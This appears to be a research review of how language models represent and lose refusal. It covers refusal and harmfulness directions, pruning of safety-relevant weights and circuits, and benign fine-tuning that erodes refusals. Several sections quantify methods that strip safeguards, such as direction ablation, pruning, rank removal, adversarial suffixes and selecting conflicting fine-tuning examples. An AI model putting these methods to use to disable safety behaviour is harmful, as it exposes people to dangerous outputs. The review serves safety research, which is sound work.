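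"Certainly" usually opens a compliant answer, so the harmfulness direction cannot have produced it just by making refusal more likely. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" was already the correct answer for the cake, and it is also a word used to refuse, so a push towards refusal would favour it whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. In a second example in Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No" for a request about making a bomb, which suggests such a push.

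The separation matters most for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. A detector they built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) similarly report in *Minionese* that, in some languages with less training data, classifiers could still detect harm in the activations of models that complied.

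A model can therefore represent the harm in a request well and still fail to refuse. Its safety behaviour is shallow by the carry-over measure, but more training on what counts as harmful might not help much. The model needs a more reliable connection between recognising harm and refusing.

### What the refusal decision depends on

Harm is only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested how much of the rest affects refusal in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The study found a three-dimensional set of directions that separate moral from neutral text, then copied larger and larger parts of that set between 42 pairs of matched requests. As the copied part grew, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters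 of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions.

Removing the refusal direction from Olmo 3 barely changed its moral judgement score, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. This is consistent with refusal being shallow and using little of the model's knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal did depend on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive. In gpt-oss, the model's own reasoning could switch its answer from compliance to refusal, or the reverse.

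Refusal may appear to occupy few directions partly because of where researchers measure it. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use, with a statistic that equals k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions. At the handover token, where the prompt ends and the answer begins, the statistic was between 8 and 15 in all four models. At tokens in the body of the request, it was above 33 in each of the three models with a reported figure. Any decision measured at the handover token therefore has few dimensions to occupy, whether or not it concerns safety.

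### Competition with the task

Refusal's entanglement with helpfulness is clearer in how a model responds to instructions about format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The model refused many of the open-ended questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. For the questions it refused most often when open-ended, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and under 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts.

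They also switched off ten attention heads that help select the answer letter. The probability of a word that opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore competes with refusing, at least in Llama. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was weaker.

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, an ICML 2026 abstract, reports that neutral instructions can lower refusal rates across model types and sizes. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activations related to refusal, harm and instructions partly overlapped.

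Following instructions is a large part of helpfulness, so this is the kind of interference that critics of joint training describe. But it occurs while the model runs, and in any model that can both follow instructions and refuse, one has to take priority over the other. A model trained on the two skills in separate stages might behave the same way.

### What base models already contain

If the refusal direction exists before safety training, then no safety training, joint or otherwise, created it. Arditi and colleagues found that base models also express the direction that controls refusal in their chat versions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, studied three base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's direction to the base model induced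 refusals, and ablating it removed nearly all refusals.

The 48% is much higher than the near-zero rates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, so neither figure is a stable property of base models. Recent pretraining data may also contain refusals written by ChatGPT, so the team tested the first LLaMA 7B model, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. However, ablation did not stop these refusals.

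In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred refusal directions the other way, from base models to chat models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when they used its own direction, its base model's direction, or one from a separately trained SFT version of the same base.

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
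|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Separate SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, but the SFT model's direction worked fairly well on it. Chat training on two different datasets therefore produced related refusal directions, and neither matched the base model's. Ablating the SFT model's own direction cut its refusals only from 99% to 79%, so the finding that a single direction controls refusal doesn't hold equally well for every chat model.

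The results for Olmo 3 are similar and give more detail about timing. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.155 between the base model's direction and the final refusal direction. Unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.01, and a stricter baseline that accounted for the uneven spread of the activations rarely exceeded 0.07. The base model therefore contained a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so further pretraining did not bring the precursor closer to the final direction. The moral directions, in contrast, had almost settled by the end of pretraining, and SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees.

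Noise in the estimates cannot explain a cosine that low, because two directions computed from separate halves of the Olmo prompts were almost identical. In their comparison of training methods, Nguyen and colleagues also got cosines above 0.9 between repeated estimates of the refusal direction in most of their models.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a base model can respond to a direction that it rarely produces on its own. Kissane and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma base models could already turn the chat direction into a refusal. A base model answers many of the harmful prompts, so its difference in means may mostly reflect topic or harmfulness, and adding that difference to a chat model would then do little. On this reading, safety training mainly connects recognised harm to a response that the base model can already give. That would also fit Qi and colleagues' finding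 that base models continue refusing once an answer opens with a refusal. A small change would be enough to make this connection, whether or not the training data included helpfulness examples.

### Other behaviours with compact controls

A single direction can also strongly affect behaviour other than refusal. Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction as the difference between average activations on true and false statements. Adding or subtracting it shifted a model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They scored the effect from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. On six sets of statements, the Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 when applied to the Instruct model. The truthfulness direction had therefore formed in pretraining, before anyone trained the model to refuse.

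Joad and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear directions for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The comparison with refusal is imperfect, because steering a behaviour with a direction doesn't show that the behaviour disappears when the direction is removed. But networks seem to represent many yes-or-no distinctions as linear directions, so it is hard to treat a compact direction as a sign of conflict between helpfulness and safety.

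None of these experiments varied the training mixture. To test whether joint training reduces the number of independent directions that control refusal, researchers would train one base model on refusals alone and another on the same refusals plus ordinary instructions, then count the directions in each. But Xue and colleagues found that models trained only on refusals tend to refuse harmless prompts as well, so the usual subtraction would compare two groups of refused prompts and might find a direction for harmfulness instead of refusal. Researchers would have to compare prompts that each model refuses with prompts that it still answers, matched closely for topic.

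## Whether safety has its own weights

Even if one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, few or many weights could produce that direction. Safety training might make refusal depend on a small set of weights that do little else, or on weights that the model also uses to read, reason and answer.

If refusal is superficial, meaning a thin addition to a model that works just as well without it, deleting the weights that produce it should stop refusals and leave ability intact. If refusal is entangled with ability, deleting those weights should damage both. Critics say that joint training makes refusal superficial and also that it entangles refusal with helpfulness, but both claims can be true of one model only if they describe different weights.

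### Cutting out the safety weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made the early case for a small, separable set. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and scored each weight by its importance to a given set of answers:

score = | weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight |

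Each weight's score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. The team computed one set of scores from refusals of harmful requests and another from ordinary answers.

Many weights that matter for refusals also matter for writing any sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore selected the weights that ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Setting these to zero, less than 3% of all weights, raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning was 0.58 before the change and stayed above 0.5 after it.

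The fall from 0.58 to 0.5 removes about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. Three of the six tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average.

A second method gave a cleaner result. It splits each weight matrix into ranks, simple components that add up to the whole matrix, and removes safety components perpendicular to the utility components, the ones most important for ordinary answers. In one setting, Wei and colleagues protected the top 96 utility components out of 4,096 and removed the top 6 safety components. Accuracy stayed at 0.58, while the attack success rate reached 71% on plain requests and 97% with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to defeat refusals. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, but the model was probably still coherent because it kept its full accuracy.

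Without the step that protects ordinary answers, removing the weights that mattered most for refusals cut accuracy to about 0.35, and removing only the top safety component cut it to 0.38. Both scores are about what guessing would give. The weights that mattered most for refusing were therefore also needed for other tasks, as entanglement predicts. But a small set of other weights could be removed with little damage to anything except refusal.

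### What the alignment update amplifies

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached the opposite conclusion by studying how training changes the weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the alignment update, then used a standard decomposition to rank the directions in it by how much of the change each accounts for. The top directions form a candidate safety subspace, and some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that such a subspace is specific to safety.

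To test this, the team fine-tuned each chat model separately on maths problems and on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace and added it to the original chat model. A subspace specific to safety should preserve much of the harm and little of the improvement in maths. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random subspaces of the same size.

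The table shows the results when the subspace held a quarter of the available directions. Maths accuracy is on GSM8K, and the harm score runs from 1 to 5. Each cell lists results for the chat model, the random subspace, the alignment subspace and the full update, in that order.

| Model | Maths accuracy after maths training | Harm score after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 / 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
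| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.61 | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.72 | 1.47 / 1.50 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 1.30 / 1.40 / 1.56 / 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.30 | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |

By squared size, about a quarter of both the harmful update and the maths update lay in the alignment subspace, and about the same share lay in a random subspace. But change in the alignment directions affected behaviour more than change in random directions did. In the two smallest models, it clearly increased both maths accuracy and harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to training in these directions, whatever the training teaches.

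The evidence that the subspace amplifies both behaviours equally is weaker for the three larger models than for the smallest ones. The larger models' harm scores rose well above the random control, but their maths accuracy stayed within a point of the control's, which is about the sampling error of the test. The exception was the 3B model with three-quarters of the directions, which scored three points above the control in maths.

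The researchers also tried to remove harm by fine-tuning the models on maths data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then deleting the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Both maths accuracy and harm fell. Deleting this part lowered maths accuracy more than deleting random directions did and reduced harm at a similar rate, so the subspace did not work as a filter for harm.

Finally, they measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should both use it, since one adds safety and the other removes it. Instead, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those two updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to safety.

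These findings conflict with those of Wei and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. The alignment update contains everything the model learned in chat training, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not first subtract from it the directions that matter for ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues also could not separate their top safety components from general ability until they subtracted those directions.

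### Different prompts, different regions

If safety has its own weights, a search should find the same ones whichever harmful prompts it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten sets of prompts and several published search methods. For each method, they divided the number of components that all ten searches found by the number that at least one search found. A score of 1 means all ten searches found the same components. They then removed the components that mattered for ordinary prompts and measured the overlap again.

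| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, the score described above | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, based on weight and activation size | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small matrices added for safety training | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

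The ranges cover different models and, for the first two methods, different cut-offs. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the results of another method that looks for whole safety layers. They conclude that current techniques do not find a stable safety region, but leave open whether one exists.

However, overlap across ten sets is a strict measure. If 80% of every region were a core common to all ten, and the other 20% differed each time, the score would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 0.29, which is about the lowest figure for SNIP. Ten random selections would have almost nothing in common. The first column of scores is therefore compatible with a large shared core.

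The last column is stronger evidence against separate safety weights. Removing the utility components reduced the overlap by roughly half or more in most cases, so much of the common core consisted of weights that also matter for ordinary text. The parts that seemed to serve safety alone varied more with the prompts. For SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, nine of the ten prompt sets came from one source. Adding the ninth of these reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, but then adding the tenth set, from a different source, reduced it by 23.7%.

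Li and colleagues compared which weights the searches selected, but not the effects of removing each set. Removing either of two sets could be enough to stop refusals even if they had few weights in common.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such a case. They looked for refusal circuits, which are small sets of units in the feed-forward blocks that can produce refusals when all the other units in those blocks are off. They used an optimiser to choose units so that the circuit alone would refuse and the model without it would write harmful answers.

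In three base models, circuits with less than 1% of the units refused every harmful prompt in a new test set, while the full base models refused 16% to 48%. The optimiser's objective did not reward the circuit for answering harmless prompts, so a circuit that refuses everything would also score 100%. Stronger evidence comes from deleting the circuit, which raised the attack success rate on the HarmBench test set from 33–48% to about 90% in all three models. Deleting the same number of random units had much less effect.

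When the researchers repeated the search on the same model, the new circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26 with each other. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their units. Refusal therefore doesn't depend on one unique set of weights, even in a single model.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example in Llama 3.1 8B. Two pruning methods, one from the 2024 study, each disabled refusal, but the sets of weights they removed overlapped by only 0.02%. That figure may be misleading, because the 2024 method removes about 2,600 times as many weights. If the overlap is the intersection divided by the union, as elsewhere in the paper, it could not have exceeded about 0.04%, and 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

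### One direction with many sources

Sets of safety weights can have little overlap even if the model has a single refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when its activations score above 6 on that direction, and ten groups of weights each add 1 to the score on a harmful prompt, for a total of 10. Deleting any four groups lowers the score to 6 and stops the refusal, so one search could find groups 1 to 4 and another groups 5 to 8, with no overlap. Subtracting the direction from the activations would always stop the refusal, because it removes all ten contributions.

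The groups need not be specific to safety either. To recognise a request as harmful, the model has to understand it, and it uses the same weights to understand harmless requests. Only the last step, from recognising harm to writing a refusal, needs weights of its own. Specialised weights can therefore control refusal while relying on weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

Ponkshe and colleagues reconcile the findings in a similar way. They accept that steering along a direction controls refusal in a given model and layer, but argue that this doesn't show that a stable set of directions encodes only safety and survives further training.

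The paper's activation test would also have missed a single refusal direction. The test compared the main directions in the activations for maths prompts and harmful prompts, which overlapped about as much as the directions for two sets of harmful prompts. But two sets of prompts that shared 99 out of 100 directions and differed only in the refusal direction would still have an overlap score of 0.99.

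On this account, both predictions about removal hold, but for different parts of the model. The final control over refusal behaves like a superficial mechanism, since researchers can remove the refusal direction or a few selected weight components with little loss of ability. But deleting the weights that matter most for refusals reduces the model to guessing, as expected if they are entangled with its general abilities. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly conclude only that some refusal behaviour is modular, based on studies that locate refusal in particular components.

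A model keeping its abilities after losing refusal therefore doesn't show that safety training left the rest of the network unchanged. The pruning methods are designed to find weights whose removal does little other damage, and removing a few weights can disable refusal even if it also depends on many others.

### Weights for writing harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues mainly studied the weights that help a model write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse. Using a version of the same importance score, they selected weights that made harmful answers more likely but didn't matter for ordinary answers. Deleting about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000 sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

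Most general abilities survived the pruning. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. But harmful answers also dropped sharply when the researchers had disabled refusal, so extra refusals don't explain the whole drop. The method separated factual recall less cleanly. When the team pruned the weights behind it, factual accuracy and harmful answers declined together.

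The weights for harmful answers were also much easier to separate in chat models than in base models. In Olmo 3, this separation grew during training. After SFT, disabling refusal removed most of it. From the DPO stage onwards, the researchers could impair harmful answers even with refusal disabled.

Olmo 3 mixes safety data with general data in both of those stages, so joint training did not prevent this separation, though it may not have caused it either. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they cannot distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. The result also concerns the ability to write harmful answers rather than refusal, and they could remove either one while leaving the other intact.

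### Confining safety training to a few weights

Yu and colleagues controlled which weights safety training could change, rather than removing weights afterwards. They fine-tuned models on refusals with no restriction, with changes limited to the refusal circuit found beforehand, or with changes limited to a random set of weights of the same size. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Weights that training could change | Attack success rate, HarmBench | Maths accuracy, GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
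|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0.8% |
| No restriction | 17.0% | 45.8% | 18.8% |
| Random selection | 18.9% | 49.1% | 2.8% |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% | 48.9% | 1.6% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that safety training reduces ability because changes to refusal circuits also affect weights that serve other purposes. But training a random selection of weights preserved maths ability as well as training the circuit did, which counts against part of this explanation. Changing fewer weights seems to have mattered more than avoiding particular ones. Cai and colleagues found much the same when they trained a random quarter of attention heads.

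The choice of weights mattered for safety. Across four runs per model, training only the circuit gave an average attack success rate of 5% to 11%, compared with 13% to 20% for training randomly selected weights. But the models still learned a good deal of refusal when only random weights were trained, so where refusal ends up depends partly on which weights the developer allows to change.

The circuit-trained Llama's low over-refusal rate is less impressive than it appears, because it partly reflects fewer refusals of borderline prompts of any kind. On XSTest's harmful prompts, which closely resemble the harmless ones, the model still had an attack success rate of 62.0%, barely below the base model's 64.5%. Unrestricted training lowered the attack success rate to 50.5%.

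### Training on safe answers alone

None of these studies compares a jointly trained model with one that learned the same refusals separately. Ponkshe and colleagues come closest. Besides testing the developers' chat models, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B only on answers labelled safe and repeated the subspace tests on the resulting models.

The safety-only update was no more specific to safety than the full alignment update. Its top directions again amplified both maths training and harmful training, and its main directions overlapped more with the maths update's than with the harmful update's. The researchers got consistent results using DPO on a set of safety preferences instead. Taken at face value, these results mean that safety training can share its directions with general learning even without separate helpfulness data.

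The comparison is a poor test of joint training, though, because the safety-only models were not very safe. The safety-only Llama 2 had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version, so it had learned only a fraction of the safety behaviour that the comparison was meant to locate.

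## Why later fine-tuning removes refusals

Training a model on other tasks also tests how firmly it has learned to refuse. Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own examples of coding, customer service or medical questions. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals were shallow by the durability measure.

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that even benign fine-tuning can remove refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers. They then gave each model the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

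| Model | Before and after Alpaca | Before and after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data only partly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original rate.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes without testing either. The model might forget its safety training, or fine-tuning for helpfulness might make it less harmless because the two goals conflict. The second suggestion resembles the argument against joint training. But this study and the later ones on benign fine-tuning all start from finished chat models, so they measure how fragile refusal is and can't show whether joint training made it fragile.

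### What newer models show

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

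Whether refusal weakened depended heavily on the kind of data. It weakened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on general or coding instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on school maths problems or medical exam questions. Those three were all versions of OLMo 2 trained on maths.

The damage also varied between models. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA, the versions of Llama 3.1 8B that lost refusals went from complying with 0.7% of harmful requests to between 34% and 59%. The versions of Qwen3-32B that lost refusals went from 2% to between 13% and 22%. Updating all the weights did more damage, raising Llama's rate to between 54% and 84%. With the same model and data, changing the random seed could shift the result by up to 26 percentage points, so a developer can't learn much about the risk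 from one test run.

### Conflict from particular examples

One explanation is gradient conflict. During joint training, safety examples counteract any update that would weaken refusal. Later fine-tuning usually has no safety examples, so when a benign example's gradient happens to oppose refusal, nothing counteracts it.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that some benign examples weaken refusals far more than others. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how much their gradients resembled those of harmful answers rather than those of refusals. As gradient conflict predicts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 67% after training on the 100 examples most like harmful answers, compared with 13% after 100 random examples and 4% after the 100 most like refusals. The ranking worked less well on Dolly, where the rate was 17.5% after the supposedly safest examples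 and 8.2% after random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs.

If a few conflicting examples cause the damage, developers could protect refusal by leaving them out. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was Meta's released chat model, and the other two had received extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The researchers trained all the weights of each version on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for low conflict according to one of two published rankings. The table shows attack success rates on the same 330 harmful instructions.

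| Version | Before | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict, He ranking | 100 low-conflict, Guan ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra safety training, 256 | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra safety training, 10,000 | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The attack success rate stayed above 52% in every case. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how badly safety degrades, but that safety can collapse without it.

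The low-conflict examples may not have been low in conflict. Guo and colleagues describe their version of the ranking by He and colleagues as measuring only how much an example resembles harmful answers. But an example can look nothing like a harmful answer and still train the model away from refusing. When He and colleagues ranked examples by resemblance alone, fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples least like harmful answers still gave an attack success rate of 53%. The rate fell to 4% only when they also took refusals into account.

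*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ranks examples to find outliers, without comparing them with safety data, so its ranking doesn't properly test the conflict explanation either. To do that, researchers would have to select examples whose gradients don't oppose the gradient for refusing, and check that this stays true as training proceeds.

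### Updates that start harmless and bend

That last condition matters because the gradient changes as the weights change. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can damage safety even if the first update doesn't affect it.

They measure the damage as the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers on safety prompts. This safety loss is zero before fine-tuning and can't go below zero, so the original model sits at the bottom of a bowl. For small changes to the weights,

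safety loss ≈ ½ × the sum over all directions of (curvature × distance moved²)

Curvature here means how sharply the loss rises in a given direction. It comes from the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The argument then needs three conditions:

1. **Few sensitive directions.** Almost all the curvature lies in a small number of directions, so movement in any other direction hardly affects safety.
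2. **A harmless start.** The first fine-tuning update has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can weaken safety even when its first update doesn't. Both weights start at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and the safety loss is ½y², which depends only on y. At the start, the fine-tuning loss falls fastest if x increases and y doesn't change, so the first update doesn't affect safety. But once x is above 0, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so later updates increase y and the safety loss rises.

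If t is training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), x is about t and y is about t²/2 early in training. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises y from about 0.005 to about 0.02. The safety loss depends on y², so it grows with the fourth power of t, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 2⁴ = 16. If the first update had already moved y, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only 4.

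This is a reason to distrust defences that identify the sensitive directions once and then block the first updates from entering them. It could also explain why safety seems to fail suddenly, since a fourth-power curve is almost flat before it rises steeply.

The theorem behind it gives only a minimum for the damage, and only early in training. This minimum shrinks if the first update overlaps at all with the sensitive directions, because that overlap could initially cancel the later drift. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, the theorem guarantees nothing about the very start of training.

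Fourth-power growth also can't last long in practice. Cao and colleagues saved checkpoints from one run of each model and dataset. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. If damage had followed the fourth power throughout, those 25 steps, an eighth of the training, would have produced only 1/4,096 of it. Compliance isn't the safety loss in the theorem, but a gap that large suggests that any fourth-power phase ended within the first few steps.

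Springer and colleagues found that a few directions held most of the curvature in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which supports the first condition. They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, models trained on explicitly harmful answers or on bad medical or financial advice scored higher than models trained on ordinary data. However, one set of Alpaca examples did a lot of damage without a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the score did not track harm.

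None of this tests curvature coupling, which distinguishes this account from ordinary gradient conflict, because either mechanism would leave a damaged model further along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues say that measuring the coupling directly still takes too much compute.

Fine-tuning didn't damage safety in every model. Training with LoRA on 100 maths problems left Llama's average harm score at 1.10 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.11 before, but raised Qwen's from 1.24 to 3.63. The theory allows for this difference because its conditions might hold for one model and not the other, but predicting it would require measuring those conditions before training.

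### A broken route from recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues prefer a third explanation. They think the fine-tuned model still recognises harm, but that fine-tuning disrupts routing, their term for the late step that turns recognition into a refusal.

The highest attack success rate in their experiments was 85.7%, in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, after they trained all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples. This training also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 66% to 52%, a loss of about a third of its margin over guessing. The corresponding version of Qwen2.5 7B shows the loss of refusals more clearly, because its attack success rate rose from 0% to 72% while its MMLU score fell by only 3 points. Attack success rates were much lower after LoRA training on 100 examples, at 24.5% for the same Llama version and 0.1% for Qwen. After 5,000 examples, they had risen to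 59% and 21%.

To locate the change, the researchers measured sharpness, the curvature in the most sensitive direction of each part of the network. Extra safety training had made most layers about a hundred times less sharp. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made the middle layers even less sharp, but raised sharpness in the last layer's feed-forward block by a factor of 11.2. When the researchers applied the same fine-tuning to a model trained on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, sharpness for those questions rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer.

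Guo and colleagues interpret the 11.2-fold rise in sharpness as a sign that fine-tuning makes the refusal route fragile. The rise could equally result from the model having stopped refusing. They computed sharpness from the gradients for a set of target refusals, and those gradients are larger when the model finds the refusals unlikely. If the probability of a refusal's first token drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the slope of the loss at that token goes from 0.1 to 0.5. Sharpness depends on squared gradients, so that token's contribution could rise about 25 times. The model remained fairly good at the science questions, so we would expect their gradients to grow less. But the drop in refusals wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change may still be informative.

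The researchers ran two other experiments on the activations where the answer begins. In the first, they decoded each layer's activations as though they were the final output. Words that open a refusal still gained strength through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but words that open a compliant answer gained more. In the second, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing.

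The 96.9% is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because the model computes its next word directly from the final layer's activations, and copying them should restore nearly all of the safe model's preference in any case. The smaller recovery from copying earlier layers' activations is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers evidently steered even the safe model's activations back towards compliance.

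### Harm that the model still recognises

Cao and colleagues tested the other half of the routing explanation, that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests. They trained linear classifiers on each original chat model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template, just before the answer starts. Zhao and colleagues had found that harmfulness shows up at the first position and the decision to refuse at the second.

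The researchers measured the gap between the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores, and divided this by the original model's value. A result of 1 means fine-tuning left the separation unchanged. As a control, they trained a second set of classifiers to tell long requests from short ones. The table gives medians.

| What the classifier separates, and where | Refusal kept | Refusal weakened |
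|---|---|---|
| Harmful from harmless, end of request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harmful from harmless, just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Long from short, end of request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Long from short, just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the models that had lost their refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, and so did a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The separation shrank only immediately before the answer, where harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

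The control shows that part of this effect is unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, which disturbs whatever information the activations carry at that position, including the length of the request. But the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell well below the separation between long and short ones only where refusal had weakened.

Recognition of harmful requests may not survive quite as well as the first row suggests, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other collections, models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the contrast between the positions remains. A classifier can detect information without showing whether the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no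 claim about cause.

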